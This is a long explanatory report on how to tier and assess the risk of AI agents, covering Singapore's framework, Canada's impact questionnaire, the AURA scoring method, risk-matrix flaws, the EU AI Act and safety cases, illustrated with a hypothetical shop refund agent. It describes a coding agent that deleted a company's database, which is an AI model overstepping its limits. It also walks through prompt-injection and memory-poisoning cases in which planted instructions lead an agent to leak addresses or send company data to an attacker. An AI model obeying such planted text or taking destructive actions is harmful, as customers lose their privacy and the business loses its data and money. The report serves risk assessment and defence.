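| One customer's address sent to another | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| A promise that the shop won't keep | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Deleted order records, with a read-only login | 3 | 1 | No |
| Deleted order records, with the website's login | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The top two rows describe the same weakness. The risk stays in the review if the team scores the worst-case exposure, but disappears if it scores a single refund. The register's wording allows either, so a team could drop its main financial risk without breaking any rule. The team should score the worst case. A cap of ten refunds a day would limit the weekend loss to a few thousand dollars, and the team could then justify dropping the risk.

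The choice of threshold matters just as much. For early-stage startups, GovTech suggests keeping risks with an impact of at least 4 and a likelihood of at least 3, or any risk with an impact of 5. The shop might count as a startup as well as a retailer, and under the startup threshold, only the risk of a leaked address would remain. GovTech advises organisations to adjust the scales to their circumstances, and a small shop should do so because a $20,000 loss that would barely affect a large retailer could put it out of business.

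GovTech Singapore's guidance isn't fully consistent about the cut-off. A worked example in its *For AI Developers* multiplies the two scores and keeps only products above 9. The weekend of wrong refunds scores exactly 9, so that method would drop it.

One of the controls for the remaining risks, at Level 0, would change the agent considerably by limiting official messages to standard processes with predefined templates. If the shop's reply template has fields for an order number and a delivery date but none for an address, a hostile email can't get an address out through a reply, even if the model follows the email's instructions. Customers with unusual questions would have to wait for staff, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for removing most of the agent's worst risk.

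Other controls are harder to apply as written. One at Level 0 requires human confirmation of "high-impact or irreversible tool actions", while a nearly identical one at Level 1 covers only high-impact actions. Like IMDA's advice on irreversible actions, the Level 0 version would require staff to approve every reply. Another control is to get the user's confirmation before a transaction, which is useless when the user is the customer who wants the money. The control that keeps personal data from the agent unless strictly needed appears only at Level 2, so a team that stopped at Level 1 would miss an easy way to protect addresses.

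GovTech recommends a comply-or-explain approach, in which a team either adopts a control or records why it didn't. The shop could write that staff don't approve individual replies because the templates contain no private fields. Someone can check that reason later, as they could a written assumption in a threat model.

GovTech expects an organisation to spend 6 to 12 months adapting the full framework, including pilots with two or three systems. That makes sense for a government or a bank with dozens of agents, but not for a shop with one. The shop can use the register without adapting it, and would at least find prompt injection listed there.

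### Tiering actions or tiering whole systems

Dayos sorts individual actions into tiers, while the pharmaceutical group MSD, also in Singapore's framework, sorts whole agents by their level of agency, which takes account of permissions, data and human oversight. Lower-level agents get a quick review, mid-level agents go through an impact assessment, and higher-level agents need a review of their technical design and sometimes testing.

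Tiering whole systems takes less work and makes it harder to overlook how an agent's permissions add up. But it can be wasteful when an agent does both trivial and dangerous things. With a single tier for its IT agent, Dayos would have had to review either status enquiries too heavily or software releases too lightly. Tiering by action also gives a team a reason to remove the most dangerous actions, as Dayos did with a tenth of its tickets. Similarly, the shop had staff handle all refunds over $100. But as the PocketOS deletion showed, such limits hold only if the agent's credentials enforce them.

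Scoring each type of ticket separately can also miss risks that arise from combining them. In Dayos's Tier 1, an impostor could ask for a password reset, log in as the employee and then request access to more systems. The impostor could confirm both actions himself, and no engineer would see either. Whether this would work depends on how Dayos verifies people's identities, which the case doesn't describe.

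IMDA gives a similar example in its OpenClaw study. An attacker plants two instructions in the agent's long-term memory at different times. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report. The second is to copy any such collection to an external backup. Each looks like ordinary office advice, but when the agent next writes a financial report, it sends the company's data to the attacker.

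GovTech's framework handles this only partly. It counts capabilities for the system as a whole, so a capability still counts when the work is split among several agents. But the register lists risks one capability at a time. Khoo and colleagues mention "combinatorial risks", which arise when capabilities interact, among the risks that remain after a team has applied its controls. By then the team may already have dropped the individual risks that make up the combination.

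Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has a safeguard for one version of the problem. A developer can permanently approve a type of command, such as downloading documentation from a certain website. If a later command starts the same way but also writes an unexpected file, the system can ask for approval again. The safeguard works when both actions are in one command, but it wouldn't connect a password reset on Monday with an access request on Tuesday.

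A modest agent has few enough types of action that a team can check every pair. With *n* types, there are *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairs, counting each action paired with itself. The nine ticket types that Dayos gives as examples make 45 pairs. The refund agent's four types of action (looking up an order, replying, refunding and passing a case to staff) make ten, which two people could discuss in half an hour. Looking up an order and then replying can leak an address, and refunding repeatedly can cost $20,000. Checking pairs won't find every harmful sequence of three or more steps, but it finds both of the refund agent's main risks.

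The same check applies to new tools. If the shop let the agent update the email address on an order, it would have five more pairs to consider. Although the new action looks harmless and is easy to undo, combining it with replying would defeat the safeguard that replies go only to the address on the order, because a stranger could have the agent change that address first.

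## Canada's impact questionnaire: turning risk into a score

IMDA lists what makes an agent risky but leaves each organisation to decide how much each factor counts. Canada's federal government has fixed the weights in advance. Before a department lets software make or support a decision about a client, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), a scored questionnaire. The score determines which safeguards the department must adopt.

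The requirement comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. The Secretariat is the staff of the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. The directive covers simple rule-based programs and statistical models as well as AI agents.

### From answers to a level

Suppose a department uses an agent like the shop's to refund permit fees of up to $100. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, divides 65 risk questions into six areas. The scores in the last column are invented.

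| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum | Fee-refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, who is affected, risk of exploitation | 10 | 22 | 7 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 | 6 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 | 7 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
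| Impact | Effects on rights, health, money and the environment; reversibility | 20 | 52 | 8 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, bias | 16 | 55 | 18 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** | **48** |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails, ways to appeal and privacy safeguards. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from the raw score:

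*current score = 0.85 × raw impact score, if mitigation is at least 80% of its maximum; otherwise, current score = raw impact score*

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. The peer-review column follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, and the last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Notice to clients | Who decides |
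|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | The system may decide alone |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The system may decide alone |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice, plus published documentation about the system | A person makes the final decision |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, with two independent reports | Same as Level III | A person makes the final decision |

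The fee-refund agent's raw score of 48 is 28% of 169, which puts it at Level II. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, the deduction lowers the score to 40.8, or 24%, and the agent drops to Level I. With 61 points, the agent would stay at Level II and the department would need a peer review, which Level I does not require. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

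At Level III, a person would have to make the final decision on every refund, which would turn the agent into the supervised refunder from the shop example. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that institutions using agents under the directive need a way to apply its conditions to the agent's work. The final decision is easy to identify in a single ruling on a permit, but less so when an agent may take twenty steps, several of which could affect the applicant before anyone sees the result.

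### How a dangerous system can score low

The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but for risk questions it means that a team that investigates less can face fewer checks. For example, if the fee-refund team couldn't answer data questions worth six of its points, its raw score would fall to 42, just under 25%, and the agent would be rated Level I without any deduction.

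Adding up the points also lets harmless answers offset severe ones. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact, 60 points in all, and 39 of the 109 points available elsewhere has a raw score of 99. Good mitigation lowers that to 84, or just under 50%, so the system is at Level II and may decide alone. The formula allows this result, though few real systems would get the worst possible answer to every impact question.

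The areas also fit agents imperfectly. They mostly concern the decision and the people it affects, and none is devoted to what the system's accounts and tools let it do. Giving an agent a payment key that can refund any amount might barely change the score. A department should find the key in the separate security risk assessment that the directive requires, but a small team that borrowed only the questionnaire could miss it.

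Peer review should catch some of these errors, because reviewers must first check the answers against the evidence and confirm the level. But Level I systems get no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also skips the review that could have caught the mistake.

### What is known about published assessments

Departments must publish their results, so outsiders could rescore a sample of the systems and count the differences. Nobody seems to have done this, so we don't know how often assessments are incomplete, inconsistent or too low. Most of the available evidence concerns how few assessments there are.

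In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted five published assessments in the directive's first years. They suggested that the number was low because the pandemic had diverted staff, many institutions might not know about the directive, and it exempted systems from before April 2020. The Secretariat, where they worked, had not disciplined anyone under the directive. By 2024 the count had reached 18, according to *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* in The Conversation.

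Those numbers are much smaller than the 409 systems in the federal AI register of November 2025, but the register also includes early projects and tools that make no decisions about anyone. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use. They also found that the entries omit much of the human judgement and training needed to run the systems, information an auditor would need to check an assessment.

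The people who manage the tool told the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that IT staff had completed many early assessments and that mixed teams did better work, according to the group's *AI Governance on the Ground*. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, since few programmers know how a refused benefit affects a family. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Parliament that departments had looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet" and that nobody had developed one, according to openparliament.ca. Two departments could therefore adopt the same safeguard to very different standards.

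The form may also lead teams to adjust their answers. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of three such questionnaires, notes that only Canada's scores the answers in real time. A team that sees its score is one point above a boundary can go back and change an answer, either to correct it or just to lower the score.

For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool used in employment insurance gives the tool a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, and places it at Level I. No outside expert had to confirm these results, but anyone can read the 20 pages of answers and dispute them. The raw score should not be divided by today's maximum of 169, because the department used an older version of the questionnaire.

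### AURA, a score for single actions

Canada scores a whole system before release. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a score for each action an agent is about to take, which the agent's own software can calculate while it runs. A language model reads the action and its context, such as an untrusted website or an unverified user. It picks the relevant dimensions of risk, such as privacy, consent and reversibility, and rates the action on each from 0 to 1. A person can correct the ratings, and the system stores them for reuse on similar actions. The total is a weighted average:

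*score = 100 × (u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + … + uₙaₙ) / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)*

Here *u* is the weight of a dimension and *a* is the action's risk on it. If several contexts apply, *a* is a weighted average across them. With the sample thresholds, the agent proceeds by itself below 30, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and calls in a person at 60 or above.

Suppose the refund agent is about to email a customer's address to a stranger, and AURA uses ten equally weighted dimensions. The action gets 1.0 for privacy, 1.0 for reversibility and 0.1 for each of the other eight. The score is 28, which is low enough that the agent sends the email.

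AURA has a second number that would catch this. It measures how unevenly the risk is spread:

*concentration = 200 × the weighted standard deviation of the ratings*

For the leaked address, the standard deviation is 0.36 and the concentration is 72 out of 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing the outliers when the score is low but the spread is high. However, their sample thresholds use only the total, so a developer who copied them would lose the benefit of measuring the spread.

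The same thing nearly happens in their own example, in which a web agent is about to sign a user up on an untrusted site. Consent gets 0.80 and autonomy 0.72, but the total is 58, two points short of the threshold for human review. The agent instead asks the user to confirm an email address and prove their identity, which seems sensible here.

That example is the only demonstration. Satta Chiris and Mishra say that AURA reduces unintended registrations and data leaks, but they report no measurements of either. They also do not compare its scores with experts' ratings or with later harm. They acknowledge that language models can respond differently to equivalent wording, which matters when two points separate a confirmation prompt from a human review. If the scoring model reads a hostile email as context, the email may be able to lower its own score.

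In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) use a simpler score for agents at financial institutions. It combines the greatest potential harm (1 to 10), the degree of autonomy (1 to 5) and a capped score for tools. They prove that adding tools alone cannot raise an agent's tier, so a long list of harmless tools can't make an agent look dangerous. But a tool that is dangerous only in combination with others wouldn't raise the tier either, unless somebody also raised the harm score. They tested the framework on 17 simulated agents.

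### Cox's critique of risk matrices

The most common way to score risk is with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. GovTech's two five-point scales form one. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can rank a small risk above a much larger one.

If a risk matrix counts a likelihood as high above 0.5 and a loss as high above $50,000, a 0.49 chance of losing $49,000 rates low on both scales, despite an expected loss of about $24,000. A 0.51 chance of losing $1,000 ranks above it because its likelihood rates high, even though its expected loss is $510, about 47 times smaller.

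A defender could say that such cases are rare and that a rough ranking still beats none. Cox's main result is that this isn't always true. When likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse outcomes are the less likely ones, a matrix can do worse than ranking at random. Three invented risks show how:

| Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Likelihood rating | Loss rating |
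|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $5,000 | $3,500 | High | Low |
| 40% | $35,000 | $14,000 | Low | Low |
| 10% | $65,000 | $6,500 | Low | High |

The middle risk is the largest, but it is the only one that rates low on both scales, so the matrix wrongly ranks it below each of the other two. A coin toss would on average get one of the two comparisons right. The same error occurs along the whole line on which these three risks lie, where the likelihood plus the loss in units of $100,000 equals 0.75. Every risk on that line that rates low on both scales has an expected loss above $12,500, while every risk that rates high on one scale has an expected loss below that amount.

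Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox's view that risk matrices can be "very useful" when frequency and severity are positively correlated, along with his warning that negative correlation may be common in practice. The correlation is probably negative for agents, since a support agent is likely to make many small mistakes and very few disastrous ones.

Matrices can also underrate harm that is minor each time but frequent. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues about two fuel leaks, rated under an American military standard. One spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top rating for frequency, so the weekly leak ranks higher because each spill is larger. But the more frequent leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much.

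The shop could make this mistake with the ratings in the previous section, which dropped a single wrong $100 refund but kept a weekend with 200 of them. Forty single errors a year would cost $4,000, while a 10% yearly chance of the bad weekend has an expected cost of $2,000.

But expected loss isn't the only reasonable way to rank risks. A shop that can absorb a $4,000 loss but would close after losing $20,000 should worry more about the weekend. That justifies giving rare, ruinous losses extra weight, but not ranking a 70% chance of losing $5,000 above a 40% chance of losing $35,000.

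Cox's proof is about matrices, so it doesn't apply directly to Canada's questionnaire, but the questionnaire has the same problem with cut-offs. Raw scores of 45 and 84 lead to the same level, while scores of 41 and 45 lead to different ones.

### The case for scoring anyway

Answering Canada's 106 questions would take about three and a half hours at two minutes each, though gathering the facts and consulting lawyers would take longer. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* explains that anyone is free to adapt the questionnaire. A private team would have to rewrite it, because questions about legal authority are mostly irrelevant to a shop, and leaving them at zero would lower its percentage score.

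The same answers always produce the same level, regardless of who calculates the score or how much they want to launch. But two teams may answer the questions differently. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends risk matrices, concedes that they can give misleading results when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. Those people would presumably produce misleading assessments without a matrix too, and it would be harder to show where they went wrong.

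The best argument for scoring is probably that it leaves a record critics can challenge. A critic can do little with a manager's statement that "we consider the agent low-risk", but can dispute a privacy score of 1 out of 5 by pointing out that the agent reads home addresses. Critics can also challenge the weights. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board's staff set them by judging how much each question mattered compared with the others. Someone who disagrees can change a weight and see whether the impact level changes.

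### Design choices that reduce the errors

Letting one severe answer override the average fixes the worst fault of both Canada's formula and AURA's. A rule that sends any rating of 0.8 or more to a person would have stopped the address leak, and it would also have sent the web agent's sign-up for review. AURA already lets developers add such rules. The override causes more false alarms, as in Liu and colleagues' scheme, but a team can limit them by using it only for harm that the team can't undo.

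Unknown answers should get the highest risk score instead of the lowest. The fee-refund team would then have a reason to find out what data its agent uses, because each answer could only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Scores just below a boundary should count as the higher level. With a 10% margin, any score above 38 would count as Level II, including the agent's 40.8, so whether an expert reviews the agent would no longer depend on one mitigation point.

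To avoid Cox's reversals, a team can estimate each risk's likelihood and loss and multiply them before sorting the risks into categories. The estimates may be poor, but the labels "high" and "low" rest on the same guesses and discard part of the information. The shop can rank its financial risks this way in a few minutes. It has no good dollar figure for a leaked address, so that risk should go to a fuller analysis under the override, whatever the other scores are.

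An organisation with many agents can also send a random sample of the low-scoring ones for full review. If a department has experts check four of its 40 Level I systems each year, it will gradually learn how often its questionnaire misses something serious. Canada could do the same across its departments, starting with the assessments it has already published.

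## The EU AI Act: legal tiers set by purpose

The EU AI Act places a system in a legal tier mainly according to its purpose, rather than adding up points for dozens of features as Canada's questionnaire does. The tier determines what the provider and the deployer must do. The provider is the company that develops or commissions the system and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A shop that builds its own agent on a rented model is probably both.

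### The four tiers

| Tier | What belongs there | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Practices listed in Article 5, such as social scoring, or reading employees' emotions from their faces or voices without a medical or safety reason | Nobody may sell or use AI for them |
| High-risk | Safety components of certain regulated products, and the uses listed in Annex III | Many duties before and after release |
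| Transparency | Systems that talk to people or generate content, under Article 50 | People must be able to learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Everything else | Spam filters, stock forecasts and most other software | Almost no duties under the Act |

A system can be high-risk and have transparency duties as well, as a chatbot that interviews job applicants would.

Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the specific uses listed within each area are covered. For example, an assistant that answers new employees' questions about company policy is related to employment, but it isn't on the list.

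An agent's legal tier depends on the purpose its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't help a provider whose advertising promotes them. If a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as intended too.

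### Exceptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system as not high-risk even though Annex III lists its use. The system has to meet one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates with examples.

| The system only... | Qualifies | Doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Scheduling job interviews | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
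| Improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Checking anonymised hiring records for bias | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Prepares for an assessment | Converting the file formats of CVs | Recommending what to decide in a particular case |

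The provider doesn't have to show separately that the system is harmless. But the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights.

No exception applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting from a CV who will do well in a job is.

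Adding a human approver doesn't take a system out of the high-risk tier either, because the system's purpose stays the same. Under Singapore's framework, though, adding one would lower the risk.

A provider that claims an exception must write an assessment before release. The assessment must describe the system's purpose and explain why Annex III covers it, which condition for the exception applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. The provider must show the assessment to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. In 2026 legislators kept the registration requirement but removed the summary of the grounds for the exception from the form. Outsiders can see which condition a provider relies on but not its reasoning, whereas Canadian departments publish their answers. None of these requirements apply if Annex III doesn't list the system's use.

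### The position in December 2026

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most other rules |
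| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems released before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Small providers need these standards more than most, because a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the Act. Without them, each provider has to work out how much testing is enough.

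The Omnibus also leaves a lasting gap for systems already in use when the high-risk duties start. The duties will apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private company that releases an applicant-ranking agent in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. If a competitor released the same agent in January 2028, the rules would apply.

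The classification guidelines are still a draft. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even then, the guidelines won't be legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a company that departs from them will probably have to explain why, since national authorities are likely to start from the Commission's reading.

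The Act has no separate tier for agents. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes that show which technologies a certification body is competent to assess. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats several agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system. A company therefore can't escape the high-risk tier by having one agent extract skills from CVs, another compare them with the job and another sort the results. A later passage in the guidelines could be read to mean that any component of an agentic system loses the exceptions, whatever the system's purpose. The final version ought to clear this up.

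### Classifying the refund agent

Suppose the shop sells to customers in the EU. Its team could classify the refund agent in five steps:

1. **Is it an AI system?** Yes. It uses a language model to work out what to write and do.
2. **Does the Act prohibit the use?** No. Answering support email is not among the banned practices.
3. **Is it a safety component of a regulated product?** No. Under the Omnibus, a system used solely for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
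4. **Does Annex III list the use?** Probably not. The closest area is essential services, which covers public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. A refund for a lamp is none of these.
5. **Does Article 50 apply?** Yes. Customers must learn that they are writing to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and the provider must mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect.

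The refund agent is therefore probably subject only to transparency duties. The law firm Cobalt stresses that the delay to the high-risk rules didn't affect these duties, and mentions a voluntary code of practice on marking content. Like every provider and deployer, the shop must also help its staff understand AI, but the Omnibus doesn't require a specific level of knowledge.

The tier would be the same if the refund limit were $5,000, or if the payment key had no limit at all, but small changes of purpose could alter it. The agent now passes difficult complaints to whoever is available. If it instead chose staff by their performance ratings, it would be allocating work according to personal characteristics, which is a high-risk use. Detecting anger in customers' voices would also be high-risk, because it relies on biometric data, but detecting it in typed emails would not.

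The shop could also change the agent's purpose by accident. Job applicants may write to the support address, and a manager might ask the agent to pick the best five. If the shop adopted this as a regular use, the support agent would become a high-risk recruitment system, and the shop would become its provider.

None of these changes needs a new credential, and the manager's request doesn't need a new tool, model or data source either. A team that relies on those triggers for re-review would miss the request, so "a new purpose" should be a trigger too.

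If the refund agent scored customers for likely refund fraud, it would be profiling them. That wouldn't add fraud checks on shop refunds to Annex III, because the profiling rule only removes exceptions for uses already listed there.

### Classifying an agent that ranks applicants

Suppose the shop advertises a job and uses a second agent to read 200 applications. This agent can open a folder of CVs and show the manager a ranked list. It can't send email, change a file or reject anyone, and the manager makes every decision.

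The first three steps give the same answers as before, but Annex III lists recruitment, including analysing applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission describes a nearly identical tool as high-risk. That tool produces rankings such as "top 5 candidates", which recruiters are free to ignore. None of the exceptions applies. Ranking involves a judgement about each applicant, so it is neither a narrow procedural task nor mere preparation. No human has yet made a decision that the agent could improve or compare with earlier ones. The agent also profiles the applicants, which alone would rule out an exception.

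Several systems with more privileges are regulated less strictly. An agent that schedules interviews can read calendars and write to applicants, and one that acknowledges applications can send email, yet both qualify for an exception. A tool that helps an applicant rank vacancies is outside Annex III. It may match CVs to jobs much as the shop's agent does, but the applicant controls it and the employer never sees the result.

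### What a purpose-based tier misses

| | Refund agent | Applicant-ranking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can move money | Yes | No |
| Can write to outsiders | Yes | No |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Needs supervision | Passes, if the manager's screen loads nothing from the web |
| EU AI Act | Transparency duties | High-risk |

The Act assigns AI systems to tiers by their effect on people's rights, health and safety. An agent that ranks job applicants can do serious harm if a manager trusts its list. If it marks applicants down for gaps in employment, women who took time off to raise children may never get an interview. A credential inventory would not reveal this risk, because the agent needs no dangerous credential to cause the harm.

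An agent's legal tier is a poor guide to its privileges. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably have been in the lowest tier, since Annex III doesn't list routine programming work. Providers of high-risk systems must address cybersecurity, but a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. A team that screened agents only by legal tier would therefore clear one with an unlimited payment key. It would clear the ranking agent if it looked only at privileges.

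### What the high-risk tier requires

The shop's duties for the ranking agent would depend on whether it built the agent or bought it.

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Check the quality of training and test data | Make sure the data it feeds in is relevant |
| Write technical documentation and instructions | Tell employees and applicants about the system where the Act requires it |
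| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Test accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Watch for problems and suspend use if necessary |
| Run a quality management system, assess conformity and register the system | |
| Monitor the system after release and report serious incidents | Report serious incidents |

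For employment systems, the provider assesses conformity itself and doesn't need an outside certifier.

Cost estimates vary widely. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected a provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, and a deployer to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A study for the 2021 proposal put the cost of creating a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, which may be the most relevant figure for a company without one. These are all forecasts, because the duties haven't started.

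Even at the lowest figures, the ranking agent would be a poor investment for the shop. At three minutes each, the manager could read all 200 applications in ten hours. If the shop hires often enough to need an agent, it would do better to buy one from a provider that spreads the cost over many customers. The shop would then take on only the deployer's duties.

The European Parliament and Council's Omnibus gives small companies some relief. They may use a simplified form for technical documentation, which the Commission must create. Those with no partner or linked companies may also meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. If the AI Office sets up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems, small companies get priority access. The Omnibus extends part of this relief to somewhat larger companies.

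Fines are also lower for small companies. For most breaches, the maximum for a large company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small company faces the lower of the two, so a shop with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €30,000.

A company's small size does not put its AI system in a lower tier. Under the Act, the company can scale its quality management system to its size, but it must provide the same level of protection.

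### Can companies classify their own systems?

The best-known evidence dates from 2023, when the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, classified 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft law. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mainly in employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety.

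The study doesn't show how often companies get the answer wrong today, because its sample wasn't random and the law has changed since. Legislators added the exceptions in Article 6(3), which removed some systems from the high-risk tier but gave providers another set of conditions to interpret.

Official documents from 2026 suggest that the difficulty remains. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council concede that the Act's original definition of a safety component wasn't clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and they rewrite it. Safety components were one of the areas where appliedAI had trouble three years earlier.

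The Commission's draft guidelines help with common cases, but some of their distinctions are subtle. A tool that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description is exempt. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because it then influences who can get the job. The guidelines also exempt a system that organises CVs, because this is a narrow procedural task, but they mistakenly cite the clause for preparatory tasks. The system is exempt either way, but a provider has to name the right condition in its assessment, so it can't safely rely on the draft for this example.

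Providers probably put their systems in too low a tier more often than too high a one, because they classify their own systems and a high-risk result costs them money. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they first have to notice the problem. A provider that wrongly decides its system is outside Annex III doesn't register it, so authorities won't find it in the database.

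### Do other laws cover dangerous permissions?

A critic could fairly object that a law about AI risk should regulate an agent that can empty a bank account more closely. Defenders of the Act can reply that it was meant to work alongside other laws. The Omnibus confirms that data protection law still applies, and cybersecurity and liability law cover other kinds of harm. For the refund agent, this reply holds only in some cases.

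| What goes wrong | Main law | Does it make the shop limit the agent's access? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's address reaches a stranger | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes |
| The agent deletes order records | GDPR, for the customers' personal data | Partly |
| The agent pays out $20,000 in wrong refunds | None specific to this loss | No |
| The agent makes a promise the shop won't keep | Contract and consumer law | Only indirectly, through the threat of claims |

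The reply is strongest for personal data. The GDPR applies even to small shops and requires security measures appropriate to the risk. Accidentally deleting personal data can count as a breach, just as leaking it does, and the shop must normally report a breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Giving the agent write access to every customer record when it only needs to look up orders would be hard to defend. But the GDPR doesn't specify how many hours a team should spend looking for such problems.

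EU cybersecurity law is less likely to apply to a shop this size. NIS2, the main directive on network security, exempts most small companies. The Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products that companies put on the market, and its main duties start in December 2027. It would apply to a company that sold the refund agent as software, but probably not to a shop that built one for its own use.

Liability law mostly applies after damage has occurred. New EU product liability rules cover software released after 9 December 2026 and let people claim for injury, damaged property and the loss of private data. A business can't use them to claim for its own lost records or mistaken payments. If the refund agent pays the wrong people, the shop bears the loss, and nothing in these laws would have required the shop to check the payment key's limit before release.

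## The Nimrod safety case: when the argument is written but not tested

None of these laws would make the shop check the limit on its agent's payment key, but writing a good safety case would, because each step of the argument needs evidence. The method fails if nobody tests the steps. In 2005, Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, after nearly four years of work. The following year a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had listed the hot pipe that started the fire as a hazard, but nobody had assessed it properly.

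### The parts of a safety case

| Part | What it does | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | States what is safe and for what use | The agent is safe enough to answer the shop's support email |
| Sub-claim | Gives one thing that must be true for the top claim to hold | No refund above $100 can go through |
| Evidence | Records a test, an inspection or past experience | A developer tried a $101 refund with the agent's key, and the payment system rejected it |
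| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | The payment system applies the same limit to every refund made with that key |
| Condition | Limits when the claim holds | The agent can't reach any other key that issues refunds |

Teams often leave out the argument. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists faults that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has found in real safety cases, beginning with assertions in place of reasoning. One rejected refund supports the sub-claim only because the payment system treats all refunds made with that key alike. If staff could switch the limit off during a busy week, the same test would be much weaker evidence.

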